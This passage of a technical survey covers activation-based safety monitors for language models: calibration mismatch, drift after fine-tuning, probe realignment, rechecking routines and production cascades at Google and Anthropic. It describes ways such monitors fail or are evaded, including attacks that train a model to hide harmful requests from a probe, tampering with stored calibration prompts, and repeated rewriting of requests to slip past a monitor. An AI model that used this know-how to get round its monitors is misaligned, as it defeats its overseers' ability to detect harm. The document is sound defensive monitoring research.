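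The audit has other limits. Gao had seen earlier results for the first two settings. Of the 969 refusal requests in the test, 207 also appeared in the official training data, though removing those requests barely changed the results. The AgentDojo test had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance, and covered only one kind of attack. Both agent tests used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao did not measure the burden of reviews or blocked tasks. Gao also did not choose the four settings at random, so the audit cannot show how often activation monitors fail in general.

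### When calibration data do not match live data

In AgentDojo, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced them on 18.7% to 20.0% of cases with safe attempts. The activation monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which implied with 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate was at most 8.9%. But 14 of the 75 test cases scored above the threshold. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more doing so would be 0.17% if the calibration and test cases were independent and came from the same distribution.

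At least one of those assumptions was therefore probably wrong. Gao concludes that the distributions differed. The calibration and test cases came from different user tasks, so the test tasks may have produced higher scores. The 100 calibration cases may also not have been fully independent, because AgentDojo combines each user task with several malicious instructions. In that case, the calibration set may have contained much less information than 100 separate tasks would.

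Calibration can work well when the calibration and test sets are similar. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict when an agent's run was about to fail, using records of actions and tool results rather than activations. They split the runs of each of four benchmarks into training, calibration and test sets, and chose a conformal threshold intended to give false alarms on 10% of successful runs. The actual rates were mostly between 7% and 12%.

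Bista and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by calibrating on legitimate emails from one archive and testing on another. For a BERT-based classifier, the conformal threshold for a 1% limit gave a false-positive rate of 2.1% when they calibrated on the Enron emails and tested on the SpamAssassin collection, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. Claude's rate was 0.6% in both cases, so the effect depends on the detector as well as the data.

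They also show that the average false-positive rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of normal calibration data and normal live data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If 5% of normal live requests are of a kind missing from the calibration set, ε can be 0.05, and setting α to 1% guarantees only that the average rate is at most 6%. The earlier example with Swahili in 0.5% of normal traffic comes close to this bound because the detector flagged almost all of the Swahili requests.

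The bound is little help in practice because a builder rarely knows ε for future traffic. Every guarantee in this section, whether average or with high confidence, assumes that live normal units resemble the calibration units. If they don't, more calibration data of the old kind only estimates the wrong threshold more precisely. As with Swahili, the overall rate can also be low while one group has many false alarms. In AgentDojo at the 5% limit, the text monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks set in the chat program Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred. To guarantee a limit for each group separately, the builder needs enough independent calibration units from every group, at least 59 each for a 5% limit, and needs to rescore them all after a model update.

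## Rechecking the monitor when the model or its inputs change

Tehabsim and colleagues use the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on new traffic. Calibration transfer probably failed in Gao's AgentDojo test, even though the model had not changed. Updating the model can also make a threshold wrong, because the same text may then produce different activations (representation drift).

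### How much drift each score tolerates

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has a 1% false-positive rate in the whitened Gaussian model with 4,096 coordinates, and a harmless update moves the mean of every coordinate by 0.1 standard deviations. The change in each coordinate is small, but together the changes add 4,096 × 0.1² ≈ 41 to the average score and raise the false-positive rate to about 3%. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations in every coordinate adds 217, which raises the average score to the threshold, so about half of normal activations trigger an alarm. The 5% rise in variance described earlier has nearly the same effect.

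Drift can also make the monitor raise too few alarms, which is harder to notice. If every variance falls by 5%, false alarms practically stop, but recall for a failure with a shift of 14.6 falls from 50% to about 1%.

A linear probe's score changes only if the drift has a component along the probe's direction. A shift of 0.1 in every coordinate has a length of 6.4. If its direction is unrelated to the probe's, it typically moves the score by about 0.1 standard deviations, which raises a 1% false-positive rate to 1.3% or lowers it to 0.8%. If the whole shift lies along the probe's direction, nearly every normal activation raises an alarm.

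Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, both overall and along the direction of a probe for harmful requests. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so one unit is one standard deviation. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions, the average activation of harmless prompts had moved 29 units, about 0.04 of them along the probe's direction. After 25 steps on safety data, it had moved 51 units, about 2.1 of them along the probe's direction. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate rose from its 1% target to 1.6% after the general training and 21% after the safety training.

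An update can also rotate the direction that separates bad cases from normal ones. If a failure shifts activations by 5 standard deviations along the probe, and an update rotates that shift by 35 degrees, the shift along the old probe falls to 5 × cos 35° = 4.1. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate then falls from 99.6% to about 96%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees between four base models and eight models trained from them. The original probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones with similarly alarming words.

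Drift that looks small in each coordinate can be large overall. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding random noise of 0.02 to the vectors that a toxicity classifier uses reduced AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50. The paper equates this noise with a turn of about one degree, but 0.02 is the noise in each coordinate of a vector of length 1. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, enough to turn the vector by about 31 degrees. The noise is independent for each input, and the paper warns that real updates may behave differently.

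### Probes after compression and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The tests covered four monitoring targets, six layers and five training samples for each probe. Five of the twelve kinds of update were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Three kept the added matrices separate, three merged them into the model, and one, called QLoRA, trained them on a quantised model. Three of the quantised versions were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations.

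Only 1.9% of the 840 quantisation cells lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none fell below 0.70. With LoRA, 43% of cells lost at least 0.05, whether or not Duan merged the matrices, and with QLoRA, 54% did. About 14% of cells in each of these groups fell below 0.70. Since merging made almost no difference, the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the operator runs the model.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Cells losing 0.05 or more in AUROC |
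|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

These medians cover all twelve kinds of update, including the nearly harmless quantisation. The high-stakes probe lost the most recall at a 1% false-positive rate, although its AUROC barely changed. The recall figures are rough because a 1% rate allows only one false alarm in test sets with at most 150 normal examples each.

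Duan suggests that personal information may be encoded in directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than the directions for broad concepts such as harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models to remove personal information from text, so they may have changed the activations that the personal-information probe uses. But training on a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe for it, since the probe for unsafe requests stayed comparatively stable after safety training.

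Most of Duan's probes used the last token of the prompt. In a smaller comparison of 12 cells, probes on the model's reply lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Monitors for deception, which often have to read the reply, may therefore need more frequent checks than the prompt results suggest.

### Mapping new activations onto old ones

Duan repaired the probes without new labels by realigning the activations:

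1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and record both activations for each prompt at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one.
3. Multiply every later activation from the new model by A before giving it to the old probe.

Suppose normal activations lie around (0, 0) and failures around (5, 0), and the probe's score is the first coordinate. An update rotates the space by 90 degrees, which moves the failures to (0, 5). The old probe now gives both groups an average score of 0. A matrix that reverses the rotation returns the failures to (5, 0), and the probe works again. The builder can estimate this matrix from ordinary prompts if their activations vary in both coordinates.

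If the update had moved the failures to (0, 0), no matrix could help, because multiplying two identical groups by the same matrix leaves them identical. For a linear probe with weights w, the realigned score is

wᵀ(Ax) = (Aᵀw)ᵀx,

which is the score of a new linear probe with weights Aᵀw. If realignment restores AUROC, some direction in the new activations must still separate the failures. The signal has therefore moved, and the update has not erased it.

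Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair. It repaired all 111 by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half the lost AUROC. On average, though, the realigned probes for both personal information and harmful requests returned to about their original AUROC. The personal-information probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Realignment failed when Duan used a random rotation or matched old activations with new ones from different prompts, so the repair depends on the real correspondence between the two models.

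Retraining the probes supports the same explanation. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new truthfulness probes made fewer errors on the fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of how many labels they were trained on.

High dimension limits how well a builder can estimate the matrix A. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, A has 12.8 million entries, and with fewer than 3,584 prompts many different matrices fit the data perfectly. The builder therefore has to restrict A, for example with ridge regression, which penalises large entries, or orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections.

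### Describing activations by their angles to examples

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces each activation's coordinates with its angles to a fixed set of example activations, called anchors. With 300 anchors, each activation becomes a list of 300 angles, however many coordinates the model has. Rotating the whole space, anchors included, leaves these angles unchanged. A probe trained on them can therefore work on a different model.

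They tested this on XSTest by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the old probes' drop in AUROC, in hundredths, for four combinations of training method and number of examples.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Angles within one layer | Angles across six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

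Angles across six layers were much more stable than ordinary activations. Angles within one layer were more stable than ordinary activations on the smaller model, but less stable on the larger one in all four conditions. The ordinary probes each used a single layer, so we can't tell how much of the six-layer gain comes from using angles and how much from using more layers.

The results do not fit the rotation argument well either. In the table, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor activations from the old model, so the anchors did not rotate with the activation space. When they recomputed the anchor activations with the updated model, the losses of the one-layer probes on Qwen2.5-7B fell by about half. But the six-layer probes did no better on that model, and on Qwen2.5-3B with 512 training examples their losses rose from 3.3 to 5.8 and from 3.6 to 6.5.

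Moving an angle-based probe to an unrelated model is riskier than keeping it after the same model is updated. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a math solution would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79.

### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

Duan mainly measured AUROC, as did Bakker and Louizos. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same but more normal cases exceed the old threshold. In the Gaussian model, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

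Shire and Kim found almost exactly this when they moved a probe for harmful requests from the base version of Mistral 7B to the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell by less than 0.006, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. Across 18 such comparisons with publicly released models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Duan's criteria, a drop of 0.05 in AUROC or an AUROC below 0.70, would not have flagged any of the 18.

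The only large drop in recall, from 74% to 37%, was between two versions of Mistral's instruction-following model. The false-positive rate also fell, to about a twentieth of its former level, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Eight of the ten large rises came from one group of nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and its instruction-following version. The other two came from a second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the results do not show which kind of update is riskier.

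Realignment did not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted the realignment on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, far fewer than the number of coordinates. The false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases they tested with ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 with orthogonal Procrustes. A builder who realigns a probe therefore still has to reset its threshold.

### Scores fitted without labels

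All of these update experiments tested trained probes. No published work appears to measure how the false-positive rate of a Mahalanobis or other density score changes when someone updates the language model but not the detector.

The geometry suggests the problem could be worse for such scores. After 400 steps of training on general instructions, harmless activations in Shire and Kim's Mistral model had moved by about 16 units, the smallest movement in their nine fine-tuning runs. In the whitened Gaussian model with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 16 raises a 1% false-positive rate to nearly 70%. Shire and Kim rescaled each coordinate separately and did not remove correlations, so the Mahalanobis distance could rise by more or less than this calculation suggests.

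Related work also indicates that ordinary drift can hide a real problem. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tested whether the size of the change in activations after fine-tuning could identify inputs that trigger newly trained behaviour, and reported that it could not separate the different behaviours fine-tuning had introduced. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) first trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. This reduces ordinary differences between the two models, so any that remain are more likely to come from hidden behaviour.

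### A routine for rechecking

The builder should store the prompts behind the reference and calibration sets, because a new model's activations can't be computed from old activations alone. After every update, the builder runs the calibration prompts through the new model and counts how many score above the old threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten should. This check needs no new labels.

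Counting alarms is unreliable for lower target rates such as 0.1%, where only one prompt in 1,000 should raise an alarm. An alternative is to estimate the rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the old scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a threshold of 2.33, and the new ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.1. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false-positive rate is 4.8%. This estimate assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which may be wrong far from the mean.

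Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted an update as damaging if it at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate.

| Check | Damaging updates flagged | Other updates cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
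| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The last check flagged almost half of the harmless updates because a distribution can change without affecting its upper tail.

What to do next depends on what has changed:

- If only the false-positive rate is wrong, reset the threshold on the stored prompts. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target.
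- If AUROC or recall on stored bad examples has fallen, realign or retrain the probe, then reset the threshold.
- If the detector is a Mahalanobis or other density score, any fine-tuning is a good reason to refit it by running the reference prompts through the new model. The builder then sets a new threshold with separate calibration prompts.
- If the model is the same but users bring a new language, task or much longer inputs, collect new normal examples. The old prompts will give the same scores as before, so they cannot reveal this change.

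Given Duan's results, quantisation may need only the quick count. A builder with many probes can also check the ones most likely to fail first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, mostly from measurements taken before the update. When only 30% of cells could be rechecked, choosing them by this model's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

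When the inputs change, a detector often needs only a new threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026), which detects backdoors without using activations, kept an AUROC of at least 0.96 on three types of prompt, although scores for normal inputs differed between types. On a fourth type, summarisation, its AUROC fell to 0.87.

None of the label-free checks measures recall. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to hide one category of harmful request from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering the AUROC check or the estimate of the false-positive rate. A check on 47 to 99 stored harmful prompts per category detected all three of these attacks. They designed this check after seeing the attack, and an attacker who knew the stored prompts might evade it.

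### What can go wrong when refitting on live traffic

Live traffic is a plentiful and current source of new normal examples, but it may contain unnoticed failures. Suppose a failure shifts activations by 22 standard deviations and the Mahalanobis distance detects it 99.6% of the time. If the builder refits the detector on live traffic in which 1% of requests contain this failure, the variance along the shift rises from 1 to about 5.8. The failure then adds only about 82 to the squared distance instead of 484, and recall falls to about 7% while the false-positive rate still looks normal.

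Setting the threshold from live traffic has a similar risk. Suppose an operator always flags the highest-scoring 15 of every 1,000 requests. If 10 are harmful, the monitor can catch them all, but if an attack raises the number to 50, it can catch at most 30%. Shire and Kim tested a rule like this, which keeps the threshold at the same rank among live scores after an update. Recall fell to between 21% and 32% when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, and was at most 7% when the share was 25%.

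Even without an attack, recomputing a monitor's normalisation statistics from live traffic can cause more false positives. Shire and Kim's probes first standardise each coordinate, using a mean and standard deviation from training data that were half harmful. Recomputing these from live traffic with only 1% harmful prompts raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times its target.

Stored prompts are safer only if nobody can tamper with them. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, resetting the threshold reduced recall to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Ten are enough because a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold near the tenth-highest score.

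Reviewing a sample of live requests before refitting reduces the risk. If 1% of requests contain the failure, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Rarer failures are easier to miss, but they also weaken the refitted monitor less. In the Mahalanobis example, if only 0.1% of requests contain the failure, recall after refitting is still about 88%. The review works only if the reviewer can recognise the failure, which may not be possible when a model lies in an otherwise ordinary reply.

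## Running the monitor in a live service

Google and Anthropic report running activation probes in services that the public uses. They have published much more about how the probes perform on test sets than on live traffic.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is the most detailed account of running a monitor in a live service. Researchers at Google DeepMind built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini, but the error rates below come from test sets.

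### Why long inputs cause trouble

The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. They also built test prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories, because some users send whole codebases. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, and an attention probe missed 88%. Both probes average over tokens, which dilutes a brief attack. In the earlier attention probe example, the bad token that gave a score of 6.0 in a text of 100 tokens would give only 0.002 in a text of 900,000.

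Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. The MultiMax probe scores each token in several ways, then adds up the highest score for each way. It missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 ways of scoring flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

The researchers chose a design based on the compromise described earlier, taking the highest average over short windows. Suppose the token scores in harmless text are independent and follow a standard Gaussian. The highest of 900,000 scores is then typically about 4.8, so a passage of ten tokens that each score around 3 does not stand out. But the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens is typically about 1.5, so the passage's average of 3 is easy to detect. The chosen probe also weights some tokens in each window more than others,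 as an attention probe does.

The first four rows of the table show the share of harmless inputs that each detector flagged, and the other five show the share of attacks it missed. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to judge the text.

| Input | Linear, averaged | Attention | MultiMax | Selected window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
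| Harmless: short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Harmless: long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks: short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks: long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
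| Attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks: disguised as part of a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

No detector was best on every type of input. The selected probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash in conversations and in stories. The training data included only 41 attacks spread over several turns, which may partly explain the result for conversations. The rates for harmless security conversations are imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably had 61 conversations, and a rate of 11.5% would be seven conversations.

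Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times the resources. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. It independently produced designs similar to MultiMax, and the best one did about as well as the selected probe overall.

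### How much a false alarm counts

These error rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by minimising a weighted error on separate validation prompts. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers justify this weighting by noting that attacks are very rare, and they consider an occasional false alarm on a security question acceptable.

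The choice of weights strongly affects which design is selected. When the researchers reduced the weight of missed attacks from 5 to 1, the selected design's false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%. But the share of attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7% for short attacks and from 42.5% to 69.6% for disguised attacks.

### What a cascade costs

A cascade uses a cheap detector on every request and an expensive one only where needed. The Gemini version works as follows:

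1. The probe scores every request.
2. If the score is at or below a lower threshold, the request passes.
3. If the score is at or above an upper threshold, the system flags the request.
4. If the score is between the two thresholds, a language model reads the request and decides.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and the language model uses 1 unit of compute per request while the probe uses a ten-thousandth of that. Running the language model on every request uses 1,000,000 units. If the probe checks every request and passes 8% of them to the language model, the cascade uses 100 + 80,000 = 80,100 units, about a twelfth as much.

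The Gemini researchers report that a cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's cost. They give the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all requests cost the same, a fiftieth of the cost would mean passing on 2% of them. Long requests cost much more than short ones, so the saving depends on which requests the probe passes on. The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain because the error bars overlap.

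A weaker detector can improve a stronger one if they make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found this in laboratory tests at Anthropic on requests about biological weapons. Some cascades did slightly better than their more compute-intensive second stage alone, probably because the first stage had removed more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct alarms. The probe in these tests used a moving average that weighted each new token's score and the previous average equally. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

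The compute used by the first stage can matter more than the share of requests it passes on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic cascade whose first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that. The researchers then replaced the small model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the total to about 0.055, an eightfold saving.

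### Anthropic's probe on real traffic

The Anthropic probe is trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads activations from every layer of Claude and scores the exchange while Claude writes its reply. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe gave the highest harm scores, so that it could score a harmless beginning as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not raise an alarm.

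If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than either alone. They also did better than two separate classifiers, whose scores were more similar to each other than the probe's were to a classifier's.

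The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can have a higher false-positive rate because its alarms lead to another check instead of a refusal. Suppose the scores of normal exchanges follow a standard Gaussian and an attack raises the score by 3. A probe deciding alone with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would catch 39% of attacks. As a first stage with a rate of 5.5%, it would catch 92%. If the second stage recognises 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade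 catches 87%.

To bring false alarms down from 5.5% to 0.05%, the second stage has to clear about 99% of the normal exchanges it receives. These are harder to classify than average, because the probe has already flagged them. An operator therefore needs to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on escalated exchanges, since its rate on ordinary traffic may be lower.

Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for its first classifiers and calls this an 87% drop. But the earlier figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the new one is a share of queries. Cunningham and colleagues also report production refusal rates of 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% for three earlier systems they tested. Two of these rates are slightly lower than the new system's, so by this comparison its main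 gain is that it uses less compute.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts (0.005 per thousand), compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system (0.019 per thousand). With only one discovery, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand, so the improvement could be partly luck. No tester found a method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

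### High-stakes requests

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested probes in the laboratory on a different target, conversations in which a model's answer, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users, but that a probe with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% could be a useful first filter.

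The cascade sent the requests whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two detectors' scores. It usually beat either detector alone. With the strongest language model, it only matched that model's accuracy, but used a fraction of the compute.

The rule might not work on live traffic. Half the test examples were high-stakes, so the median lay between the two groups. If only one request in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median would be the score of a typical harmless request, and the rule would send mostly harmless requests to the language model.

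The probe also made mistakes that a reader could easily avoid. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, apparently because of the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probe's AUROC.

### Which detectors developers use

Anthropic has continued to use probes in later models. Cyber Security News reports that it developed six probes to detect cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it was also expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, probes monitored three categories of cyber use for that model, which was released to selected organisations in April.

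OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first layer of the misalignment monitoring described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues note that its safeguards against biological misuse start instead with a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology. Such a topic filter also sends harmless biology questions to the next stage, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to pick out the harmful ones.

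Every activation detector that these accounts describe is a probe. They mention no Mahalanobis or other density-based detector in production, but one may exist, because companies do not disclose all their safeguards.

False alarms are a likely reason. Min and colleagues designed their layer-by-layer Mahalanobis detector for live use, with a safe fallback message after every alarm. At its false-positive rates of 12% to 16%, it would withhold at least 120,000 answers per million harmless requests, compared with 500 at a rate of 0.05%. The detector would be more practical if its alarms sent exchanges to a second stage instead of triggering the fallback message, since it would escalate only two to three times as much traffic as Anthropic's probe.

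### What an alarm should do

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. Logging a case for later study doesn't interrupt the user. Escalating it to another model uses computing time and may cause a short delay. A mistaken refusal leaves the user without an answer. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a 5% false-positive rate means 50,000 extra checks or mistaken refusals a day. If people have to review every alarm and can handle 200 a day, the rate can be at most 0.02%.

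Anthropic used an intermediate response for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It routed certain cybersecurity and biology queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The detectors, which Anthropic calls classifiers, may not read activations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards were triggered about 5% of the time. That would be 100 times the refusal rate in the Sonnet trial, though the two figures cover different models and kinds of request.

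This rate was partly deliberate, because Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which blocks more harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. It also started with a very broad biology classifier so it could release the model while still refining the classifier. One drawback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, was that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

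Operators can reduce the harm from false alarms without changing the detector. For the later Opus 5 models, Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals whose identity and work the company has checked face fewer blocks. By default, the programme also requires that people can review automated flags.

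Blocking also shows an attacker which attempts failed. The Gemini researchers had a language model rewrite harmful requests, and 26% of single attempts both got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten would succeed 95% of the time, although some requests are much harder to disguise than others. The researchers also warn against cascades that make random choices, because an attacker can resubmit the same request until it passes. A service that also logs alarms by account can detect repeated attempts and respond before one succeeds.
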